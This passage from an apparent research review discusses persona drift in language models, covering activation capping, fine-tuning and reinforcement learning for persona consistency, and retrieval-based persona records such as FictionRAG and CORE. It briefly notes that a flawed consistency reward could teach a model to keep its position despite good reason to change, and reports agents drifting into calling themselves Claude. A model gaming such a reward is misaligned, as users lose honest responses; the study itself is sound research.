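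Movement along the Assistant Axis doesn't look much like accumulation either. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts where the model ends up better than how far it moves. If the effects of messages simply added up, the reverse should be true. A version of the accumulation account that gives recent messages much more weight might fit this result, but Bigelow and colleagues' equation gives later examples less weight.

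Repeating the heartbeat is no better as a test. With Paul's description, up to 15 heartbeats had no effect, which could mean either that the evidence for Paul was overwhelming or that heartbeats are not evidence of who is speaking. Without the description, one heartbeat was enough to produce failures in every session, so more heartbeats could not increase the failure rate.

The agents that behaved normally but called themselves Claude are a clearer problem for the account that the model infers a single speaker and writes accordingly. If it did, an agent's manner and name should change together, but only the name changed. The account would need separate variables for how an agent talks and who it identifies as.

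The equation helps explain how capping differs from ordinary steering. Enough examples can outweigh steering, but further text can't push the activations past a cap, at least in the layers where it applies. It is still unclear whether capping therefore holds up better over hundreds of turns, because the conversations that Lu and colleagues measured ended after 15 turns.

### Training a character to last

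Li and colleagues argued that the root cause of drift was a mismatch between training and use. Developers trained models to continue text or to give one good reply, but people used them for open-ended conversations. If this explanation is right, training on longer conversations should reduce drift.

*Point of Order* (2025) provides some evidence for this from simulated public meetings, in which models play the individual participants. One of its measures is how easily a speech can be attributed to the right person. Over long simulations, this measure changed by an average of 0.128 for models given only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons.

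The fine-tuned models often became easier to recognise later in the meeting. The paper attributes this to their training examples, which contained earlier dialogue. A simulation starts with little dialogue, so its context comes to resemble the training examples only as the meeting proceeds. This fits the idea of a mismatch between the training examples and the simulation's context, and suggests that a model trained on long conversations could have trouble with short ones.

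Reinforcement learning can reward consistency more directly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who scored whole conversations for consistency with an assigned persona and used the scores as rewards. Inconsistency fell by more than 55 percent. However, flaws in the consistency measure also affect what the model learns. If the measure counts any change of mind as inconsistent, the model will learn to keep its position even when there is good reason to change it.

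Both studies are about models that simulate people. An assistant's default character is a different case because it has to remain recognisable while the model helps with code, writes a villain's dialogue or comforts someone. The closest evidence comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that Open Character Training instilled a persona, including its false beliefs, in Llama more firmly than simpler fine-tuning did.

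### Keeping the persona in a separate record

A system can store the persona outside the context and retrieve the relevant parts before each reply, rather than relying on the weights or on the start of a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reviews two such systems from 2026. *FictionRAG* keeps different kinds of knowledge about a character in separate stores and looks up missing information when a reply goes wrong. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* has the model explicitly recall information about the persona before it answers. According to the review, both improved consistency in role play.

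This should help most with contradictions, such as Marta mentioning two brothers and later claiming to be an only child. It is less certain to keep her strict. Paul's history was still in the context when the agent stopped speaking as him, and BlenderBot could learn to identify its character without using that information in its replies. A retrieved description may have to go into the system prompt, or come with an instruction about how to apply it now, to change how a model behaves.

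A record also has to change when there is good reason. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a system called CORE, which looks for evidence about a persona in each new message and decides whether to revise the record, postpone the decision or ignore the evidence. It can also ask for clarification before replying. Training starts with examples of each decision and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for making correct revisions and leaving the rest of the persona unchanged.

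The option to postpone a revision is useful because one odd message is weak evidence, and a system that revised its record after each one would drift as easily as a model without a record. A wrong revision could also do more lasting damage than ordinary drift. If Marta grows lenient during a long conversation, starting a new one restores her, unless the system has written "lenient" into her record.
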